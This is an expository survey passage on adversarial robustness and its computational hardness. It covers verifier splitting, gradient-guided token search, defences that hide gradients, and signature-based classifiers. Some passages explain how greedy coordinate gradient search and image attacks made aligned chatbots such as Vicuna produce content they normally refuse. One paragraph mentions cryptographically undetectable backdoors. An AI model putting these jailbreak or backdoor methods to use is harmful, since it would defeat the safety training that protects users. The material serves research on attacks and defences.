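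For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The total is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. Interval bounds are calculated for each unit separately. Each unit can reach 1, so they give a limit of 2, even though the two units are never on together.

A verifier can lower the limit by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off, and if x is at most 0, the first unit is off. The limit is 1 in both cases. But each additional input the verifier splits on doubles the number of cases. If the network adds up 100 such pairs, each with its own input, the true maximum is 100 and the interval limit is 200. To prove that the output never exceeds 150, the verifier has to split on 50 inputs, which creates 2^50 cases, about a million billion.

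A better bound makes these splits unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives a limit of exactly 1 for each pair. Many modern verifiers use such linear bounds to reduce splitting. The hardness theorems imply that no technique of this sort can keep the number of splits small on every network unless P = NP.

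A verifier also needs to split only on units that the allowed input changes can switch, and the number of these units may depend on the number of inputs, d. Suppose a network has a hidden layer of 100 units, each with weights of ±1/√d, and the totals entering the units for a given image follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing every input value by up to 0.01 can move each total by up to 0.01√d.

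| Input dimension d | Largest change in a unit's total | Units that can switch | On/off patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.28 | about 22 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | about 42 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 150,528 | 3.88 | nearly all 100 | 10^30 |

With a fixed Euclidean budget, the number of units that can switch would be the same for every d.

Wurm lists three kinds of complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches an answer given enough time. The first kind uses solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. The second uses mixed-integer programming, in which a variable that must be 0 or 1 can represent whether a unit is off or on. The third calculates bounds and splits the problem wherever they are inconclusive, as in the example. An international competition compares such tools every year. Soltanalian, citing a 2025 paper by Kaulen and colleagues, reports continuing progress in these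 competitions but says some sets of test problems are much harder than others.

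## Searching over words instead of pixels

A language model reads text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. One backward pass still shows which replacements look promising. But gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the attacker has to check the candidates by running the model.

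With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible texts of 20 tokens. Specifying one of them takes 299 bits, more than twice the length of a 128-bit key.

| Length in tokens | Possible texts | Equivalent key length in bits | Ways to replace one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^45 | 150 | 320,000 |
| 20 | 10^90 | 299 | 640,000 |
| 40 | 10^180 | 599 | 1.3 million |

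Doubling the length of a text squares the number of possible texts but only doubles the number of possible single-token replacements. A search that improves the text one token at a time can therefore skip nearly all of the 10^90 texts, as long as the model's output reveals when a replacement brings the text closer to the goal.

In a language model, a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so one gradient is generally not enough to find the best text. It would be enough if each token had a fixed effect at each position, as with a linear classifier.

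### From tokens to numbers and back

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. An attacker who runs the model can change these numbers by tiny amounts, as Ciosek and colleagues did in their main test. But an attacker who can only type text is limited to the embeddings of real tokens.

Image files have a similar restriction because they store only whole brightness levels. An attacker can ignore this during the search and round the values at the end, which moves each one by at most half a brightness level. Rounding an embedding to the nearest token can move it much further.

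Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, describe this problem in a harmless setting. They searched for texts that strongly activate individual neurons in a language model, to learn what those neurons respond to. According to *ContextBench* (2025), the idea comes from research on image networks, where researchers had used gradients to produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Thompson and colleagues report that earlier researchers had optimised embeddings in the same way, but that replacing them with the nearest tokens could leave the neuron only weakly active.

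### A slope for every possible swap

The alternative is to keep real tokens and use the gradient only to compare possible swaps. To do this, the attack writes each token as a one-hot code, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the current token's embedding, so the model's output is unchanged. The backward pass can then compute a slope for every entry, including those of tokens that are not in the text.

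Let g be the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the embedding at one position. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is then

g · (e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, g were (2, −1) and the current token's embedding were (0, 1), which gives g · e_a = −1. A token with embedding (1, 0) gives 2, so the estimated rise is 3. A token with embedding (3, 2) gives 4, so the estimated rise is 5, and the second token looks better.

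For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, this gives 640,000 estimates. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, computing the estimates takes about 2.6 billion extra multiplications, roughly 2 per cent of what a model with 7 billion weights needs to process 20 tokens once. Finding the exact effects would take a separate evaluation for every swap, which *CamoDocs* (2026) says takes too much computation even for a single position.

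*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this use of one-hot gradients to attack a network that sorts news articles by topic. The network read text one character at a time, so the swaps were between characters. Testing every swap in a 200-character article with a 70-character alphabet would take about 14,000 evaluations, but one evaluation and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every swap.

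In one example, changing one letter changed an article's predicted label from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. On average, the attack changed 4.18 per cent of an article's characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify original and altered articles by topic, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.5 per cent on the originals to 85.7 per cent on the altered versions.

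Swapping whole words was much less successful, because it easily changes the meaning. In a test on a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in meaning. Changing one or two words under these rules fooled the network on only 41 reviews, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness, so attacks on text have to be limited by the number of changes or the kinds of words allowed.

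### Testing a shortlist

Greedy coordinate gradient uses the estimates only to make a shortlist of swaps, then runs the model on swaps from that list and keeps the best one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse, but the same search works for any goal with a gradient.

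At each step, the search computes one gradient and uses it to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, giving 5,120 candidate swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting text and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 evaluations and 500 gradients. Testing every token in the vocabulary at every position would take about 320 million evaluations over the same number of steps.

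The 256,000 evaluations cover about one in 5 × 10^84 of the possible texts. That many attempts would be enough to try every key of a cipher only if the key had fewer than 18 bits.

Thompson and colleagues used a version of this method to study a neuron in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example". Their search improved eight 12-token texts at once, testing 32 candidates per text at each of 300 steps, for a total of 76,800 evaluations. They found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates the neuron, and that combining "i.e." with "for example" activates it more than either phrase alone.

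Other researchers used similar numbers of evaluations. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) looked for 30-token passages that a text-search model would rank highly for many queries. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) looked for 10-token texts that activate chosen features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to correspond to one recognisable property of the text.

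| Goal | Tokens | Possible texts | Gradients | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a feature in Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 10^54 | 300 | up to 9,600 |
| Activate the "for example" neuron | 12 | 10^56 | 2,400 | 76,800 |
| Make a chatbot comply with a request | 20 | 10^90 | 500 | 256,000 |
| Rank highly in text search | 30 | 10^135 | 2,000 | 300,000 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the number of possible texts rises by a factor of 10^81, while the number of evaluations rises by a factor of about 30. The table shows that a useful search can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. But the researchers chose the number of evaluations in advance, for different models and goals, so the table doesn't show how many a longer text needs.

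### Why the estimates are rough

For small changes to an embedding, the slope predicts the change in activation well. If M is again the smoothness constant, now for the activation, the error for a swap from a to b is at most

(M/2)‖e_b − e_a‖².

Suppose the activation rises at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and M is 4. For a move of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.0002, or 2 per cent of that rise. For a move of 1, the predicted rise is 1 but the error can be as large as 2, so the activation might rise by 3 or fall by 1.

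An attacker changing an image can take a shorter step whenever the slopes become unreliable. In text, the model's embeddings fix the distance between two tokens, so there may be no shorter step in the right direction. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle badly, also notes that slope-based estimates are most accurate close to the starting point.

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a search for pairs of tokens that a model represents in more or less similar ways. When the search used representations from the model's earlier layers, the token swaps with the most promising slopes did not consistently improve the result. The paper compares this to taking steps that are too large in an ordinary gradient search.

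Even perfect estimates for single swaps would miss improvements that need two swaps at once. If a neuron responds to "for example" but to neither word alone, adding just one of them doesn't increase its activation. Testing every pair of swaps in a 20-token text would take about 195 billion evaluations, or six years at 1,000 a second.

### How well the slopes predict real swaps

Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true ranking on a text-search model. The swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one 9 per cent of the time and among the ten best 58 per cent of the time. A random pick from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens would be the best one 0.003 per cent of the time. The gradient therefore works well for making a shortlist of swaps but poorly for choosing a single one.

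Cardoso and colleagues checked 50 features of Gemma 2 2B in more detail. For each feature, they revisited the texts from two earlier searches, one that had ended with a high activation and one with a low activation. At each stage, they tested 64 new swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient rated highest and recorded which ones raised the activation.

Swaps near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top, so the ranking was still somewhat informative. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 tokens on the list were already in the top 0.4 per cent for their position. When Cardoso and colleagues picked tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the higher-rated ones produced more improvements.

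They also tested tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at that point in the text. Many of those that helped had very high gradient ratings, but another group of them had some of the lowest. This second group was mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose gradient ratings seem to be systematically too low.

Running the model on the shortlist catches most of these errors, because a swap that looked good but lowers the activation will score below a better one. This fits the finding by Ciosek and colleagues that token searches work about as well with predicted gradients as with exact ones. However, testing the shortlist can't recover a good swap that was left off it.

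The search can also get stuck, and where it ends depends heavily on where it starts. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "for example" neuron, starting from different random texts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases about examples, so the run that reached only 2.4 had missed the pattern. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues restarted their search on small images, every run for a given image and network ended at a similar loss.

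Cardoso and colleagues found large differences even between runs that started from the same text, because the search picks its candidates at random. For features chosen to be harder than average, the best and worst of three such runs typically differed by about 20 per cent of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text.

### Images and text in the same model

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks on chatbots in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shortly before Zou and colleagues published their method. They tried to make a chatbot produce a chosen rude word or phrase, first using two existing gradient-based searches over text, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such language, the searches succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases.

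Either Vicuna was robust to these attacks or the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had solutions. They put large numbers of short token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia and recorded which token GPT-2, an older language model, produced next. They then picked outputs that about one sequence in a million produced, and tested whether the two searches could find a sequence that produced them.

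| Tokens the search could use, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Both searches failed most of the tests even though a solution always existed, so their failure on Vicuna was no evidence that Vicuna was safe. They did better with more tokens, despite the exponential growth in the number of possible texts. The number of solutions also grows with length, and the search needs to find only one.

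The image attacks used chatbots that accept both pictures and text. A separate network turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes along with the text embeddings. Carlini and colleagues started from random images and followed the gradient with respect to the pixels for at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all the systems they tested, including MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. The average Euclidean length of the changes was between 0.86 and 3.91, depending on the system.

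Both experiments used Vicuna, which makes the comparison useful, but the attacker had far more freedom with images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits, while 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold about 450. Carlini and colleagues also put no limit on how far the image could change. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of small steps from that of having more values to change.

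The image attacks proved that some embeddings could make the language model misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find ordinary text with the same effect. Zou and colleagues largely confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna the following month. Their search could use up to 256,000 evaluations, compared with about 500 for the image attack.

### Searching text without gradients

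An attacker without access to the gradient usually needs many more model evaluations for images. The increase is smaller for text, partly because a language model's own predictions are a good source of candidate words.

Cardoso and colleagues compared greedy coordinate gradient with a search called BEAST, which needs no backward pass. BEAST builds a text one token at a time, choosing from tokens the model gives a high probability of coming next, and keeps the 128 best texts at each stage. Both methods took roughly 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor. The gradient search found the higher activation for 56.4 per cent of 486 features. It did better on features in the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last layers.

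The gradient reduced the number of evaluations. BEAST used about 41,000 per feature, at least four times as many as the gradient search, but saved time by skipping backward passes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared gradient search on language models with reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. They concluded that gradient methods were still unreliable for text and that the other three were generally preferable.

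## Networks whose gradients are hidden or useless

A designer can deliberately deny an attacker useful gradients without changing the number of inputs. Most defences of this kind make the backward pass return zeros or noise but leave the network as fragile as before, so an attacker can usually recover a useful direction by computing gradients through a smooth substitute. A few constructions based on cryptography are harder to attack because, although damaging inputs still exist, finding one would require forging a digital signature.

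### An input rounded to four levels

Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest of four levels, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, before the network sees the image. Both 0.45 and 0.451 become 1/3, so this small change leaves the loss unchanged. The slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the thresholds 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, where the rounded value jumps and the slope is undefined. For the 224 by 224 photograph, the backward pass returns 150,528 zeros, so an ordinary gradient attack never moves from its starting point.

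The rounding gives almost no real protection. For example, the linear classifier with weights of ±1/√d might still give the photograph a score of 2 after rounding. Changing every value by 0.01 could lower the score by 3.88 without rounding. With rounding, the same change affects only the values it pushes across a threshold. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is about 3 per cent of them, or 4,500 values. But each of those values changes by 1/3 instead of 0.01, which is 33 times as much, so the score still falls by about 3.88 and the label changes.

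To find the right directions, the attacker runs the defended classifier unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats the rounding as if it returned its input. The slope for each value is then its weight, so one gradient gives all the signs. Engineers use the same method to train networks that contain abrupt steps. *Compression Through Time* (2026) describes it for the sign function, whose slope is also zero almost everywhere, and uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

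A smooth stand-in for the rounding works here because each value that crosses a threshold in the right direction lowers the classifier's score a little, whatever the other values do. When individual changes don't bring an attack closer to its goal, a stand-in can't make them do so, which is why the smooth version of exclusive-or was of so little use against a cipher.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

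*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide its gradient. One is to shatter the gradient, as rounding does, so that it is missing or wrong. The attacker can get around this by using a smooth stand-in for the defence on the backward pass only. The forward pass keeps the real defence, so the attacker still sees its true effect on the loss. Using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against one defence in the study and failed completely against another.

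Gradients can also become useless by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of zero in networks that read marks on ballots, often because the networks gave their answers a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the correct class scores 110 more than the only other class. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10^−48, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. The loss and its gradient are then both zero. Using a loss based on the scores instead of the probabilities can restore the gradient.

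Gradients are random when a defence changes the image or the network at random on every run. A direction that raises the loss on one run may lower it on the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from several runs. Noisier gradients require more runs, as with the two-point estimates in black-box attacks, but here the noise depends on how much randomness the designer added and need not grow with d.

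One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied enlarged a 299 by 299 pixel photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and the defence's designers had called an attack over many of them "computationally impossible". The designers' own strongest attack left the network with 32.8 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over random samples of the combinations.

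Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, because the backward pass multiplies the slopes along the chain. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^30, and if each step doubles it, it grows by the same factor. The attacker can substitute one smooth function for the whole chain, or avoid needing the chain's slopes by searching only among images that the chain would leave unchanged.

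### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The papers reported that these defences resisted white-box attacks, but did not prove it mathematically. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| What the defence does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
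|---|---|---|
| Turns each value into a row of on/off thresholds | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Looks for attacked images by their distance from other inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
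| Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training on multi-step attacks | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training that reuses attacks on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the images and budgets differ. The two adversarially trained networks did not hide their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the networks' accuracy below what the designers had reported.

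Thermometer encoding, the defence in the first row, closely resembles the rounding example. With ten levels, it turns a value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers had built an attack for such inputs, and the network kept 50 per cent accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to zero with the same limit of 0.031 on the change to each value. Even with half that limit, accuracy fell to 1 per cent, no better than an ordinary network's.

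When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. The ramp reduced this to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that training against the weak special attack had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

Perturbations made for a different network had already reduced the accuracy of the combined defence to 67 per cent, whereas the white-box attack left it at 80. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box search must have been failing. Other signs of hidden gradients are that one step works better than many, that random sampling finds errors the gradient attack missed, or that an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.

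These defences did make attacks take more computation. An attacker needs more steps when the gradient is inexact, and several gradients per step to average over randomness. But Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a network more robust. None of the seven defences had an equivalent of adding bits to a cipher key, which can keep increasing the computation an attack needs.

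### Hidden gradients since then

Designers have continued to propose defences that hide the gradient. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) put several image compressors in front of a network for ImageNet photographs. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's perturbation. The table gives the network's accuracy with two of the compressors against a ten-step attack that could change each value by up to 8/255.

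| How the attacker got past the compressor | Hyperprior | CRDR, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Used its true gradient | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| Treated it as leaving the image unchanged | 3.2% | 50.8% |
| Used the gradient of a network trained to imitate it | 0.02% | 26.6% |

Following the true gradient achieved nothing with Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues got about the same result after 400 steps when they replaced the part of the gradient that passes through the compressor with random numbers. But attacks using the smooth imitation fooled the network on practically every photograph.

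CRDR can replace the detail it discards with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. Attacks worked better with its true gradient than with either substitute, so hidden gradients do not explain why it was more robust. Räber and colleagues attribute its better robustness to the realism of the rebuilt images. But ten attack steps were too few to measure the effect. In a test on 5,000 photographs, accuracy fell from 24.4 per cent after ten steps to 6.5 per cent after 400. With half the budget, 400 steps left 19.2 per cent accuracy at the realistic setting and 7.7 per cent at a less realistic one. Realism seems to help, but much less than the ten-step results suggest.

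A stand-in has to resemble the defence it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that ignoring the defence on the backward pass works fairly well for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly. It works much worse for diffusion purifiers, which clean an image with a generative model and change it more. A purifier's true gradient runs through many random steps, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that reported robustness may therefore reflect weak attacks.

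Stand-ins also vary in quality for spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous signals. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) recommends trying several on each image, because an attack that relies on a single poor stand-in can make a fragile network look safe.

Some defences combine several obstacles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked one that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, collects predictions from many layers of the network, and sorts them to discard the extremes. A standard set of attacks left it with 62 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

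Zhang and colleagues first ran a simple 500-step attack, which reduced accuracy to 54 per cent. They then attacked a version of the network that took the plain average of the predictions instead of sorting them, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 28 per cent, and further changes, including more averaging and a different loss, lowered it to 11 per cent.

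The final attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 gradients each, or as many as 40,000 gradients per image. That is a lot for images with 3,072 values, so a hidden gradient can make an attack need much more computation. But most of the extra computation went into averaging out the defence's noise. Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and concluded that breaking such defences is now mainly a matter of applying known ones carefully. Their first version had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large, but these figures come from the corrected version.

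Attackers can sometimes defeat a defence simply because they know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3 per cent against one who took it into account. The sample was only 60 pages, but the difference is large.

### A classifier that checks a signature

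*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proved that if secure digital signatures exist, some classifiers are safe in the way a cipher is. An attacker with unlimited computing could find a damaging input, but no realistic attacker could.

In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can produce a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check the signature. Someone without the signing key should find it infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing other signed messages.

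Garg and colleagues start with any ordinary task and a fragile classifier for it. They attach to each image a signature of that image. The new classifier passes the image to the old one only if the signature is valid. Otherwise it gives no answer, and the attack counts as a failure. The attacker may change only a limited number of bits across the image and its signature.

If all images shared one signing key, only its owner could produce new examples of the task, and the classifier's designer would have to learn the verification key from somewhere other than the examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a fresh pair of keys for every image and attach the verification key as well. An attacker could then create a new pair of keys, sign an altered image and replace the attached key. To prevent this, they lengthen the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that the classifier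 can recover the original key even after many bits have changed.

Suppose changing 10 particular bits of an image makes the old classifier misclassify it. The signature is 256 bits long, and the code spreads the verification key over 10,000 bits and tolerates 1,000 errors. The attacker may change up to 1,000 bits in all.

- Changing only the signature does not help, because the image and therefore the old classifier's answer stay the same.
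- Replacing the verification key takes more than 1,000 changes.
- Changing the 10 bits of the image fools the old classifier, but the new one refuses to answer unless the attacker also finds a valid signature for the altered image.

A damaging input exists within the budget, since it differs from the original in at most 10 + 256 = 266 bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find it by trying all 2^256 possible signatures. If there is no faster way to forge a signature, each bit added to its length doubles the work.

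The proof turns any successful attack into a forgery. The attack takes a signed image and returns a different image with a valid signature under the same key, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent. An efficient attacker's success rate can therefore exceed the old classifier's ordinary error rate by only a negligible amount.

Replacing the signature check with a smooth approximation does not help here. The attacker can ignore the check on the backward pass and follow the old classifier's gradient, which quickly leads to an altered image that would fool that classifier. But the new classifier still rejects the image. A gradient that reliably led to a valid signature would break the signature scheme.

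A classifier can't always refuse to answer, for example when a car has to react to a road sign. Garg and colleagues therefore built a second task in which the classifier always answers. Each input carries many copies of a signature, and the label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 0 has to spoil every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one forged copy, but an efficient attacker can't produce one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can, and so succeeds on the half of inputs labelled 0. The task is artificial, and the construction can't be applied to arbitrary existing tasks.

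### Why this does not protect photographs

An ordinary photograph has no signature, and adding one does not make the network better at recognising what the photograph shows. The old classifier inside the construction is as easy to fool as before. Checking the signature only detects changes made to the image since it was signed, so the new classifier also rejects an image after a harmless change to one pixel.

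The protection also works only if the attacker starts from an image that someone else has signed. Anyone can create keys in this construction, so an attacker who supplies the whole input can alter a photograph and then sign it. A camera with its own secret key would prevent this, but it would still sign a picture of a road sign with a misleading sticker. Garg and colleagues leave open whether this kind of protection is possible for a natural task such as image classification.

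They also proved the converse. Suppose attackers with unlimited computing succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, on a task whose examples are easy to generate and whose budget is easy to check. Then it must be possible to generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions which no efficient method can find. This kind of protection therefore requires a problem that is hard in typical cases, not just in a few specially constructed ones.

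Cryptographic hardness can also work against a model's users. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it triggers that others cannot feasibly find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger cannot have this protection if it enters the model only through the labels of its training examples.

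### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Defenders can also face computationally hard problems. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet.

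If one of a finite list of classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to pick it out grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 2^d candidates needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. This is evidence against the idea that robust classifiers are hard to learn because data is scarce. However, testing every candidate on those examples could take exponential time.

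They then constructed a task for which a robust classifier can be learned from few examples but is computationally hard to find. The inputs look like random noise in nearly every direction. In a few hidden directions the two classes are far apart, so a classifier that used these directions would tolerate large perturbations. But the classes have the same values for many of the averages that a learner might use to find the directions. One further input value gives the label directly, so ordinary training quickly reaches high accuracy by relying on it. An attacker can then change the prediction by altering that value slightly.

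The proof covers learners that access the data only through averages, each with a small error. Training by gradient descent works this way, because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. Such a learner needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier, even if the errors are exponentially small. As with parities, another kind of method might still succeed, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every method.

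*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to averages by relying on a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so a random string almost always differs from all of them in many places. A classifier can therefore tolerate changes to a fixed share of the bits. Someone who knows the generator's secret, the two prime factors of a large number, can tell the classes apart quickly, but a learner who sees only examples can barely beat guessing unless a standard assumption about such numbers is false.

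Here too, adding an input value that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy but robust learning hard for the defender. The attacker can easily fool the trained classifier, because it depends on that value, which anyone can change. Neither paper shows that classifying photographs is such a task, although people can recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests that robust classifiers for them exist.

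Garg and colleagues combined the two kinds of hardness by adding their signatures to a task that no efficient learner can learn robustly. An attacker with unlimited computing power can fool every classifier that an efficient learner produces for the combined task, but there is a classifier that resists every efficient attacker.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares the computing power of attacker and defender directly. It allows perturbations of any size, provided the defender can't tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones. It proves that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either an attack that fools every defender with roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands every attacker with roughly the square root of the defender's. In the second case, a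 defender using 2^80 operations would be safe only against attackers using fewer than about 2^40, a far smaller advantage than a cipher gives its user.
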